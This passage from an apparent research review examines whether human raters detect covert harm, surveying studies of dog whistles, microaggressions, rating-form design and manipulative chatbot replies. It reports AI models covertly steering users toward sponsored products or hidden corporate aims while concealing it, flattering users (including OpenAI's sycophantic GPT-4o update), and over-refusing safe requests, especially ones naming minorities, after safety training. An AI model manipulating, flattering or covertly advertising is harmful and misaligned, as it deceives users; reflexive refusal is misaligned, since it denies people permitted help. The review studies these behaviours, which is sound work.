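The workers in this test knew that dog whistles were the subject. Half of the sentences contained one, and the right answer was on the list. A preference rater comparing two newsletter paragraphs has none of these advantages and may go weeks without seeing a coded phrase. Such raters would probably do worse, though Kruk and colleagues had no unprompted group for comparison.

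Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, used a task closer to ordinary rating. They used a language model to write 30 social media posts about immigration, religion and gender, and kept only posts that passed for policy concerns, cultural commentary or factual claims. The posts contained no slurs or threats, but they borrowed their framing from hostile online communities. Raters scored each post on a five-point scale from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful", and were not told that all the posts were meant to be hateful.

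The 44 people who rated the posts in the normal way chose "clearly harmful" for only 9.5% of their ratings and "not harmful" for 23.2%. Their average rating was 2.78, slightly on the harmless side of the midpoint. They were also paying more attention than most preference raters would, because they had to write at least 50 words explaining each rating.

Before rating the posts, another 60 people had a short conversation with a chatbot. They read a story about a local dispute, such as a town meeting over housing for migrants, and answered up to five questions about how it related to their own experience. The software turned their answers into a short first-person account, which they could reread while rating. Their average rating was 3.12, and the share of "clearly harmful" ratings rose to 17.3%. Nobody had taught them anything about the posts, so Munir and colleagues think the conversation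 brought to mind knowledge that people already had but weren't using.

Another possible explanation is that participants, after several minutes discussing prejudice with a researcher's chatbot, guessed what the researcher was interested in and tried to please them. Munir and colleagues reply that people trying to please them would have converged on the same answer, whereas agreement fell, from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.111 to 0.066. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because some people are keener to please than others, which would also spread the ratings out. Since the experiment included no harmless posts, it can't show whether the conversation made people better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones or only more willing to call posts harmful.

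Half of the participants had direct experience of the subject, for instance as migrants or members of a religious minority. They found the posts more relevant to their own lives than the other participants, but didn't rate them as any more harmful (p = 0.61). This is puzzling if we expect people from the affected groups to notice harm that others miss.

### Small gaps on average, large gaps on some subjects

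*Reconsidering Annotator Disagreement about Racist Language* (Larimore, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021), a larger study, at first seems to show almost as little difference between groups. In it, 291 Mechanical Turk workers and students rated the "racial sentiment" of 5,188 tweets on a seven-point scale from very negative to very positive, with at least five people rating each tweet. The researchers found most of the tweets by searching for words connected with Black Americans. White annotators' ratings were on average only 0.071 points more positive than everyone else's.

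One reason for the tiny average is that many tweets gave people nothing to disagree about. The search words brought in a tweet about drinking a black IPA, for example. Another is that gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Larimore and colleagues used a statistical method to sort the tweets into 12 topics, and for seven of them, the gap between white and non-white annotators changed as the topic became more prominent in a tweet. They illustrate this with three tweets:

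| Tweet | White annotators | Non-white annotators |
|---|---|---|
| A meeting after police detained a Black man cleaning outside his home | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| A Martin Luther King quotation about forgiveness, suggested for Lent | 2 | 0 |
| A white person's remarks on trying to fight white supremacy | 0 | 2 |

White annotators scored the first two tweets higher and the third lower. If the study had included only these tweets, the average gap would be about half a point because the differences partly cancel out, even though the typical gap is nearly two points.

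These examples are extreme because the researchers looked for tweets on which the two groups disagreed. Each average also depends on only a handful of annotators. The non-white group combined Black, Asian, Latino and other annotators, so the study doesn't show how far Black annotators differed from white ones. The annotators also rated racial sentiment, which isn't the same as harm. One person might call the tweet about the police negative because it describes an injustice, while another might call it positive because the town held a meeting about it. Neither would have missed anything, because they would only be interpreting a vague question differently.

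Still, the study is a good warning against relying on averages, and majority votes can hide a gap between groups even more thoroughly. Suppose five people rate an insinuation. Four belong to a group whose members notice it 30% of the time, and the fifth belongs to a group whose members notice it 80% of the time. If they judge independently, a majority will flag the text about 30% of the time, which is about as often as a single member of the larger group would. A developer who sees only the final label can't tell that the smaller group usually caught the insinuation. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) warns that majority voting may sideline minority perspectives in this way, which is a good reason to keep individual labels.

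Race may also be a poor guide to who will object. In the larger of the two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes*, 641 Americans rated 15 posts, five of which were hostile to Black people without using slurs, such as "Where is white history month?" Raters with more racist beliefs tended to find these five posts less racist, and the correlation (−0.57) was very strong for research of this kind. Black raters found the posts only slightly more offensive than white raters did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they thought the posts were. The study also found no sign that white raters were harsher on harmless posts in African American English, as the researchers had expected them to be. Only about 13% of the participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference.

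People who believed that even offensive speech should be free from censorship tended to rate the hostile posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.47). Whether people should be free to say something doesn't affect whether it is racist, so some raters may have answered the question "Is this racist?" as though it were "Should somebody get into trouble for this?" But people who hold this belief often share other beliefs that could also affect their ratings, so their views on free speech may not be the cause.

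### What the missing knowledge looks like

For *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024), Gunturi, Kumar and colleagues held workshops with six Black and nine non-Black students about racial microaggressions, which are subtle and often unintended slights. The students looked at examples, explained their verdicts on 20 posts in a group discussion, and then took home about 300 more to label.

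Non-Black participants missed several kinds of post that Black participants caught:

- Some didn't know the stereotype. They saw nothing wrong with asking whether Black people find it hard to swim or why they like watermelon.
- Two accepted a post that called Black people "naturally athletic" because it sounded like praise. Black participants objected that it put their success down to their bodies instead of their work.
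- Three read a claim that Black people caused 90% of violent outbreaks as a plain statistic. A Black participant pointed out that crime figures partly reflect whom the police choose to watch.
- Several thought that a post saying the writer didn't care whether people were "black, gay, green, alien" was an expression of equality. Black participants thought it brushed aside the racism that people face.

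Black participants also treated phrases such as "not to sound racist" as a warning sign, which non-Black participants often failed to do.

These explanations are more informative than another average, but the study has limits. Gunturi and colleagues used the Black participants' labels to settle disagreements, so a non-Black participant who disagreed with them was wrong by definition. None of the nine non-Black participants was white, and most were South Asian or Middle Eastern. The watermelon stereotype is American, and someone who grew up elsewhere may never have heard of it. We therefore can't infer much from the results about what a typical white American crowdworker would miss, though they are relevant to developers who hire raters abroad. Because everyone had just attended a 90-minute session on microaggressions, unprepared raters would probably have missed more.

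Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, studied much more local coded language. They collected 1,851 tweets with pictures from young people in Chicago, many of them connected with gangs, and asked four people to label signs of aggression, loss and substance use. Two were Black Chicagoans from the community, whom a local violence-prevention organization had recommended for their knowledge of the area. The researchers deliberately gave them no definitions. The other two were social work graduate students, one Black and one white, with relevant professional experience. Because they didn't know the area, they took a long training course, in which they learned about the neighbourhood's history and gang rivalries, spent a week reading the accounts of 20 users, and received feedback on 100 practice tweets.

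The community experts saw aggression in 13.4% and 20.3% of the tweets, and the students in 2.9% and 4.8%. When the two groups disagreed about aggression, the experts had flagged the tweet in about 95% of cases. Many disagreements involved hand gestures, which appeared in 572 of the pictures. The experts knew which gang a gesture stood for and could tell "throwing up" a sign, which shows loyalty to a gang, from "throwing down" a sign, which insults it. A gesture in the picture made no significant difference to whether the students flagged a tweet.

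Interviews with the two experts turned up other examples. One recognized a handmade card as the kind that prisoners make and send home, and labelled the tweet as being about loss. Both recognized the faces in a drawing as local rap artists who had been killed. Researchers can check these facts, which makes the examples some of the best evidence that raters miss things. Students who don't know what a gesture means will agree that it means nothing, and Patton and colleagues conclude that hiring more non-expert annotators would probably not have revealed the importance of the gestures.

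But knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Patton and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been quicker to flag aggression because missing a threat could get somebody they know killed. The students may have been reluctant to label young Black people as aggressive for fear of reinforcing a stereotype. In signal detection terms, the experts probably had both better sensitivity and a lower threshold for flagging aggression, but nobody can tell how much each contributed without an answer key.

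### When experts flag less

Experts found more harm in Chicago, but amateurs sometimes find more than experts do. In 2016, Zeerak Waseem, who now publishes as Zeerak Talat, compared the labels feminist and anti-racist activists gave tweets for racism and sexism with those of amateurs recruited through a crowdsourcing platform. The amateurs were more likely than the activists to call a tweet hate speech.

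Similarly, students and community experts in the Chicago study sometimes disagreed about whether a tweet with a picture of a joint was about substance use. In about 95% of these disagreements, the students said it was and the experts said it wasn't. The students took the joint as a strong sign of substance use, while the experts were more inclined to disregard it. The amateurs in Waseem's study may have reacted to rude words in a similar way, although comparing the labels can't confirm this.

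Experts plausibly flag more text than crowdworkers when the harm depends on something outsiders don't know, and less when harmless text looks alarming. If so, expertise is especially useful for detecting covert harm. For obvious insults, the main benefit of experts might be fewer false alarms.

The kind of expert a developer hires also matters. Waseem's activists knew about racism and sexism in general from their political work. The Chicago residents knew a few neighbourhoods extremely well, but there is no reason to think they would recognize a Swedish dog whistle. In other studies, the experts are the researchers themselves. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) compares a majority vote of five crowdworkers with labels from three experts, who also wrote the paper. They know what they meant by their guidelines, but that doesn't mean they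 know what a phrase means to the people it targets.

It is harder to tell whether experts are more accurate than whether they flag more. Waseem found that software performed better when trained on the activists' labels than on the amateurs' labels. The activists may have been right more often, or they may have been more consistent, which makes labels easier to predict. The two Chicago experts' labels for aggression correlated at 0.54, compared with 0.23 for the students, but the students flagged so few tweets that a low correlation is unsurprising. The experts also disagreed with each other on 13.4% of the tweets, often over the same hand gestures that the students had overlooked, and they admitted clicking the wrong label a few times. Patton and colleagues doubt that every tweet has a single correct label.

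Raters can recognize a coded meaning and still misjudge the text. Black users of social media often repeat a racist remark when they describe an insult they have suffered, and Gunturi and colleagues note that moderators sometimes remove these posts by mistake. Kruk and colleagues found the same problem with dog whistles. In a speech they cite, Congresswoman Cynthia McKinney used "terrorist" in its anti-Muslim sense to criticize hostility to Muslims. A rater who knew the code but ignored the context would wrongly flag her speech.

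### Misses and disagreements

Some of these failures are plainly misses. Kruk and colleagues asked workers what a term meant, not whether they approved of it, and the workers gave the right meaning for only about 22% of coded sentences. Political disagreement can't easily explain that result. The hand gestures and the watermelon stereotype are similar. In each case, people lacked information that someone could have given them. Most people like them lacked it too, so the mistake was systematic, and a majority vote wouldn't correct it as it would a mistake that only a few raters made.

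Other cases look more like disagreements about values. Asking why there is no white history month is hardly coded language, and most American raters have probably heard the complaint before. When raters differ about whether it is racist, and their answers follow their beliefs about race and free speech, more information about the post seems unlikely to make them agree. The disagreement over the "gay, green, alien" post may be of this kind too. The non-Black participants understood that the writer was claiming not to see race and, unlike the Black participants, thought this was a good attitude.

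Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue in *Subjective Isms?* that researchers create much of the confusion by asking annotators about stereotypes and offensiveness at the same time. In their view, whether a statement relies on a stereotype is a fact about a culture, which an annotator can get wrong, while how offensive it is depends on the individual. They recommend collecting separate labels for the two, and suggest asking annotators whether a text refers to a stereotype about a particular group.

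This is a sensible proposal, though part of the case for it is weak. Cercas Curry and colleagues say Larimore and colleagues found that white annotators were far less competent than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. But Larimore and colleagues had no answer key, so they couldn't measure competence, and they didn't analyse Black annotators separately. The proposal also covers only some kinds of covert harm. Asking about stereotypes would help with the newsletter paragraph about the new families, but not with financial advice that covertly favours one bank.

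Separate questions won't remove all disagreement, because it is often unclear where implication begins. For *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian tweets, the researchers refined their definitions, particularly of implicit hate, in a trial with 250 tweets. Annotators then agreed reasonably well on whether a tweet was hateful, with a kappa (a measure much like Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.69. For whether the hate was implicit, kappa was only 0.51. The annotators hadn't necessarily missed any hate, but they found it hard to agree on whether a tweet stated or implied it.

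Annotators sometimes make mistakes that reflect neither ignorance nor their values. In *Not Just Who or What*, Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 judgments by 48 people of whether a word had a hateful meaning in a particular sentence. One annotator marked "napoleon" as hateful in a sentence about a woman attacking her napoleon, a kind of pastry. This was presumably a slip or a misreading, and a second opinion is a good remedy for such mistakes.

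The same study suggests that whether annotators agree with the majority depends more on the individual than on their demographic group. Hoeken and colleagues measured how strongly various characteristics were associated with agreeing or disagreeing with the majority, on a scale where 0 means no association. The association was 0.14 for the individual annotator, compared with 0.07 for ethnicity, 0.04 for age and 0.02 for gender. It was 0.29 for the combination of annotator and subject, such as appearance or profession, but with hundreds of combinations, chance alone would produce a fairly high value. Still, the result fits with what Larimore and colleagues found about topics, and suggests that a rater who is alert to one kind of insult may be relaxed about another.

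Ignorance and values are often hard to separate in the same person. Someone who believes that racism is mostly a thing of the past has little reason to learn how people hint at it, and if they don't recognize the hints, they will see less evidence that they're wrong. To object to the claim about violent outbreaks, for example, a rater has to know something about how police collect crime figures and also think that this matters when a stranger quotes a number without explaining it.

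## Do people notice covert harm in what language models write?

A search found no studies that gave working preference raters outputs with known covert harm and counted how many they caught. Developers may have run such tests without publishing them. The best published evidence comes from experiments on people who chatted with a manipulative model, compared its replies, or wrote with its help.

The closest result on harm ratings is for prompts rather than answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people's harm ratings could differ by 100 points between prompts with the same dangerous meaning but different wording. The danger in these prompts wasn't covert, but if rewording a dangerous request can change its rating this much, inoffensive wording could presumably hide a subtler harm as well.

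### Which tactics readers recognise

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, used a task much like preference rating. In video interviews, they showed 34 people eleven pairs of chatbot replies, which they had written themselves on the basis of real incidents. One reply in each pair contained a manipulative tactic, and the other answered the same question without it. For each pair, the interviewer asked whether either reply felt manipulative and which one the participant preferred. Participants counted as recognising a tactic if they found the right reply manipulative and could explain why. The results for six of the tactics show how much recognition varied:

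| Tactic | What the reply did | Recognised by |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual intimacy | Played a Disney princess and turned sexual with a 14-year-old | 31 of 34 |
| Brand favouritism | Added products for sale to advice about bedroom lighting | 31 of 34 |
| False authority | Posed as a licensed counsellor | 29 of 34 |
| Padding | Explained a simple coding bug at great length | 19 of 34 |
| Flattery | Guessed a very high IQ for the user | 17 of 34 |
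| Undisclosed source | Summarised a paywalled article without explaining where the text came from | 15 of 34 |

Fewer than half of the participants recognised the undisclosed source, exactly half recognised the flattery, and slightly more than half recognised the padding. Shi and colleagues write that these last three tactics often escaped more than half of the participants, but the counts support this only for the undisclosed source.

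The overall figures don't agree either. By one count, participants recognised the tactic in 310 of 374 comparisons (83%). By another, they recognised an average of about 7.5 of 11 tactics (68%). Whenever a participant found neither reply manipulative, the interviewer explained the tactic before continuing, so the higher figure may include people who recognised it only after the explanation. The flattery results, 17 people by one count and 25 by another, are consistent with this. If this explanation is right, 68% is the better estimate of what people noticed by themselves.

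Participants usually reacted to something they wouldn't expect in an ordinary helpful answer. Sexual talk with a child and a false claim to a professional licence were the clearest cases. Unrequested product links made people suspect a commercial motive, and a one-sided answer about an election made them suspect a political one. Other cues were invented references, sudden personal questions and praise without reasons. Some people noticed padding because it wasted their time. Experience also helped. One participant spotted the invented references because ChatGPT had often given her links that didn't match its claims. But people who rated their knowledge of AI highly were not clearly better at recognising the tactics.

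Flattery and padding were harder to recognise because they resemble good service. Participants mistook compliments for politeness and long explanations for thoroughness. Some paid little attention to the rest of a reply once it had answered the question, and others trusted the chatbot more than their own judgment. One participant said she would believe a chatbot that told her she was in the top 1–2%.

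In another pair, a user said they had stopped taking their medication, and the manipulative reply congratulated them on their courage. One participant found this heart-warming and felt deceived only when she read the other reply, which urged the user to talk to a doctor. This is a hopeful sign for preference rating because raters also see two outputs, but seeing both helps only if one is less covertly harmful than the other.

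The result for brand favouritism offers only limited reassurance, because the example was relatively easy to recognise as advertising. The user asked what colour of light helps people fall asleep, and the chatbot added a list of night lights with prices. An answer about savings that listed the drawbacks of every bank except one would be much harder to recognise as advertising.

Participants recognised the manipulation in 310 comparisons and still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of them. Among those who recognised the tactic, only one of 31 people preferred the reply with product links, but eight of 25 preferred the flattery and ten of 19 preferred the summary of the paywalled article. One participant thought that such summaries might be bad for society but liked having the information for free. If these people had been preference raters, the developer would have recorded their choices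 as votes for the manipulative replies.

The sample was small, everybody in it was under 30, and many were students of computer science or related subjects. The researchers didn't tell participants that every pair contained a manipulative reply, but most were probably looking for one after answering the same question about the first few pairs. There is also no false-alarm rate for the neutral replies to compare with these hit rates.

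### Advertising that looks like advice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested less obvious advertising on 2,012 people who often read e-books. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot to choose a book from a real catalogue, and could then keep it or take a dollar. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were among the most capable a year ago.

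| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutrally described | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

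After people had chosen a book, the researchers asked whether they had noticed any bias or steering. People who said no got a detection score of zero. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored.

The scores are low mainly because few people noticed any bias. Only 22.3% reported bias when the chatbot had instructions to persuade, and 14.6% when it also had instructions to hide the persuasion. People who did notice were usually right about which books the chatbot had promoted, with an average accuracy of 80% for plain persuasion and 68% for hidden persuasion.

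The published figures imply that about 10% of people reported bias even when the chatbot described every book neutrally. Using that as the false-alarm rate, d′ is about 0.5 for plain persuasion and 0.25 for concealed persuasion. Both are well below the d′ of about 0.9 that crowdworkers achieved when they knew they were looking for dog whistles. The comparison is rough, partly because the neutral chatbot did put sponsored books first, so people who suspected bias weren't entirely wrong.

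Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still led many more people to choose sponsored books than neutral descriptions did. When offered a dollar instead, participants who had spoken to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as the others. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. So most people who had chosen to keep their book didn't mind the sponsorship enough to change their decision, although a dollar gave them little reason to reconsider.

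Undisclosed advertising can improve a chatbot's ratings. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. Some used a version without adverts, and others used one that worked brands into its replies, with or without a "Sponsored" label. Among people using GPT-4o, the version with unlabelled adverts got higher ratings for credibility and helpfulness than the version without adverts. Each group had only about 30 people, so a larger study might not find the same difference. Some participants mistook the advertisers' links for references. A preference rater who made the same mistake would rate the reply more highly because it seemed well sourced.

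Between 67% and 88% of the people who saw adverts in the chatbot's replies noticed products or brands, depending on the version, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of the people whose replies carried a "Sponsored" label didn't notice the label, and most participants began to view the adverts negatively only when the questionnaire asked about them.

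The adverts were also frequent, with products appearing nearly eight times in the average conversation. Some experienced users recognised them immediately because other chatbots didn't behave like this. As more companies put adverts in their chatbots, people will lose that cue.

### Slant that readers agree with

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a thousand of them had help from a GPT-3-based writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had configured it to argue for one side, and 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported that side. Afterwards, only 10% of the people who shared the assistant's opinion disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30%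 of those who didn't share it.

The assistant also influenced what people wrote and thought. Participants with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side in their posts. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant had favoured social media thought social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Most participants believed the assistant hadn't affected their argument.

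The figures of 10% and 30% have two weaknesses. It isn't clear how someone who found a suggestion one-sided but reasonable should have answered. Jakesch and colleagues also asked people about their original opinion only at the end, to avoid committing them to a position before they wrote, so some people whom the assistant had persuaded may have been counted as agreeing with it from the start. Still, these problems probably don't explain the whole difference. A slanted sentence is less likely to look slanted to a reader who already believes it, so if a developer's raters mostly share one outlook, they are likely to overlook slant in that direction.

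More people notice bias when the question mentions it. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants discussed political topics or divided up a budget with a chatbot's help, and in some conditions the chatbot was politically biased. Among those who used a biased chatbot, 54% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was probably or definitely biased. But noticing the bias didn't reduce its influence on them. The biased conditions had fewer than a hundred people from each party, so the experiment could have missed a small protective effect.

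People also choose distorted text after learning that it is distorted. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI assistance. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs were AI-assisted thought the writers of those paragraphs were more opinionated, competent and privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions, yet they preferred the AI-assisted text even when the researchers made them aware of the distortions.

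### Conversations with a hidden incentive

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested a wider range of hidden aims. 1,035 people from the US and UK each chose an everyday question about money, work, health, privacy or relationships and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations, the model had secret instructions to serve an interest of the company behind it, for instance by making the user more dependent on the chatbot, encouraging them to spend money or getting them to reveal personal information.

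In two of the six conditions, the model had a harmful hidden incentive. In two others, the incentive was "prosocial", such as to point the user towards cheaper options or support from friends. The last two were controls with no hidden incentive. In one condition of each pair, the model also received a profile of the user, including their personality and values, so that it could personalise its advice.

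Participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. When the model had a harmful incentive, their beliefs moved an average of 9.7 points towards the hidden aim without the profile and 10.4 points with it. When the incentive was prosocial, their beliefs barely changed or moved slightly away from the aim. Shen and colleagues suggest that many people already held the prosocial view, which left less room for change. The average change across the four conditions with a hidden incentive was 5.8 points, compared with 1.4 in the controls. This effect is small relative to the very large variation between individuals, and personalisation made no significant difference.

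To check whether the conversations had turned out as intended, two trained annotators rated some of them from 1 to 5. Agreement was measured on 17 conversations. The annotators gave exactly the same rating for manipulation in only six (35.3%) and for whether the model was pursuing a hidden incentive in 13 (76.5%). With so few conversations, the percentages are imprecise.

The annotators could have noticed the manipulation despite the low figure, because a rating of 4 from one and 5 from the other counts as a disagreement even though both thought the conversation was highly manipulative. Krippendorff's alpha, which took the size of disagreements into account here, was a moderate 0.61 for manipulation and 0.80 for pursuit of a hidden incentive. The human ratings also separated the conversations with a hidden incentive from the controls almost perfectly. Ratings for pursuit of an incentive averaged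 at least 4 in every manipulative condition and at most 1.5 in each control.

The annotators could evidently tell that something was wrong, but they disagreed about how manipulative it was. Whether a chatbot keeps steering a conversation towards a purchase is close to a factual question, and raters can answer it by pointing to particular turns. Rating how manipulative the chatbot was also requires a judgment about how much steering is acceptable. This supports asking the two questions separately, as Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend for stereotypes and offensiveness. The annotators also saw the whole conversation, whereas someone who saw a single turn might have found nothing wrong with it.

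### Knowing what to look for

The best performance came from readers who had the most help. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which mainly concerns automated detection, includes a check by three AI security researchers, two of whom co-wrote the paper. They read equal numbers of replies from models with and without a hidden intention, and had a definition of what to look for in each category. Their majority verdict was correct for 95% of replies in the commercial manipulation category, 100% in political manipulation and 90% in emotional manipulation.

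Participants in Salvi and colleagues' study heard about possible steering only after they had chosen a book, and most hadn't noticed any. Shi and colleagues' participants did much better, perhaps because the interviewer raised the possibility of manipulation with every pair. People seem to notice far more when they know what to look for.

We can't attribute the whole difference to instructions. The security researchers were specialists, and two of them had worked on the study, so they presumably knew what its hidden intentions looked like. Shi and colleagues' participants could compare each manipulative reply with a clean one. The texts also differed, and a chatbot that poses as a counsellor is easier to recognise than one that is slightly too enthusiastic about a novel. No experiment described here gave similar people the same replies and varied only whether they were told to look for a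 problem.

The labelled version of the book experiment comes closest. The warning and labels raised the detection score from 17.9% to 35.1%, which still seems very low for people who were shown "Sponsored" labels. Salvi and colleagues suspect that many participants didn't think of a labelled promotion as bias, so they may have seen the labels and still answered "no". If so, a warning may not help much if it is too vague about what counts as a problem.

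Preference raters get more warning than people choosing a book, because their instructions usually mention harm, but less than the security researchers. Raters who are only asked to prefer harmless outputs aren't told to check whether a financial answer favours one bank, or which bank it might be. Their hit rate for covert harm is therefore probably higher than the 15–22% in the book experiment and lower than the 90–100% in the security researchers' check. Narrowing this very wide range would require a test on actual raters.

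### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and on Monday the company began to restore the previous version.

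The update had gone through several rounds of human judgment. Among other changes, it added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, OpenAI also gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one. These A/B tests suggested that users liked the new model. Most of OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good too, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy.

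The only warning came from expert testers, whom OpenAI describes as experienced model designers who know its guidelines for model behaviour well. Some thought the model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, even though people at the company had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI chose to follow the positive results from users over the vague feeling of a few experts, and later called this the wrong decision.

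The people who pressed thumbs-up were ordinary users, not paid raters, and the account comes from OpenAI, the company that made the mistake. We also can't tell from it why users approved of the model. Some may not have noticed the flattery, while others may have noticed and enjoyed it, as eight of the 25 people Shi and colleagues interviewed did. A flattering answer can also be pleasant to read but do harm later, when the user acts on it. OpenAI had already admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

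The expert testers knew the guidelines, which discourage sycophancy, and spent a lot of time with the model, but nobody had specifically asked them to check for it. They noticed a difference without recognising what it was, rather like the crowdworkers who sensed a dog whistle but picked the wrong word. They could not have recorded that impression on a form that only let them choose the better model. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to hold back a launch because of such impressions, even when the A/B tests look good.

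## Does the way preferences are collected make covert harm harder to see?

A form with no room for vague impressions is one way a rating task can keep a capable rater from noticing or reporting a harm. Anthropic's 2022 helpful-and-harmless dataset is a good place to look for others, because the company published the data and described how it collected them.

### Choosing the more harmful reply

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose between two replies at every turn. For one part of the dataset, they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. For the other, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the more harmful reply. In training, the reply they didn't choose counted as the harmless one.

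Anthropic deliberately gave the workers no definition of harm and let them use their own intuitions, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for less careful checking. It also vetted them mainly on the quality of their writing rather than their choices. When Anthropic's researchers later judged a sample of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

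Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, but Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. A worker who sensed something slightly unpleasant in a reply might well have recorded a weak preference, so such doubts would tend to drop out of the data. Anthropic also didn't expect workers to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have caught with one click.

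Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and sorted the workers' provocations into ten topics, including racist language, theft, violence and drugs. None of the ten was flattery, slanted advice or hidden advertising. Some workers seem to have struggled to think of anything harmful, and one asked the model what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup.

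The researchers then read about 4,200 of the replies that counted as harmless. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model refused the request or explained what was wrong with it. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to answer, for instance by repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were actually harmful.

Workers may have noticed the harm in some of the 43.7% of cases, because they only had to choose the more harmful reply. If both replies explain how to rob a shop and one adds a slur, a worker who correctly picks that one as more harmful also causes the other to be labelled harmless. Covert harm is probably especially likely to be labelled this way, since an insinuation looks mild next to open abuse. The audit can't show how often this happened, because it mainly checked whether the model complied with the request. Also, only one person labelled each conversation.

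Chehbouni and colleagues tested what models learn from these choices by training three small, old models that had no previous safety training. The models refused at most 1.4% of unsafe requests after training on only the helpful part of the dataset. Training on the whole dataset raised this to between 44% and 63%, but the models also refused between 16% and 34% of safe requests. Many of the new replies were apologies for not understanding the question, which is consistent with the many "harmless" training examples that were failures to answer.

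One of the models, GPT-2, refused 92% of safe prompts containing the term "African American" but only 20% of those containing "older". Some minorities came up much more often in the provocations than in the requests for help, so the model had apparently learned to associate their names with harm. This association is little use against covert harm like the newsletter paragraph about the new families in the Mill Road flats, which doesn't name a minority. It may also lead the model to refuse innocent questions about minorities.

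The researchers also removed every conversation whose prompt named an identity group. GPT-2 then refused fewer safe prompts (23% instead of 34%) but also fewer unsafe ones (49% instead of 61%). If we treat refusals as flags, d′ is about 0.7 in both cases, so the model became less ready to refuse but no better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

Some newer rating forms avoid the problem of two bad replies. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters first score each reply separately for safety, factual grounding and format, then rank the replies. A reply can therefore win the comparison and still be recorded as unsafe. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) lets raters express uncertainty on a slider instead of forcing a choice, and reports better agreement and less fatigue. Neither paper tests whether raters notice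 covert harm more often.

### One question at a time

The layout of a form can change how much harm people report even when the definitions stay the same. For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues had 917 crowdworkers label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language in late 2022. Each worker read the same tutorial, with definitions and examples, and then used one of five randomly assigned layouts. Each tweet got three labels per question in each layout.

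| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Whole batch for hate speech, then again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Whole batch for offensive language, then again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

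People labeling tweets reported the least hate speech and the least offensive language when both questions were on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this layout is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. People who first went through a whole batch looking only for hate speech reported it a quarter more often than those who saw both questions together. Perhaps people who have ticked one box feel they have dealt with the tweet. Tiredness may also matter, since people who went through a batch twice reported less of whatever they looked for second.

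The study has no reference labels to check against, so the extra labels could be correct detections or false alarms. It also doesn't separate implied hatred from open abuse, so we can't tell whether the layout matters more for covert harm.

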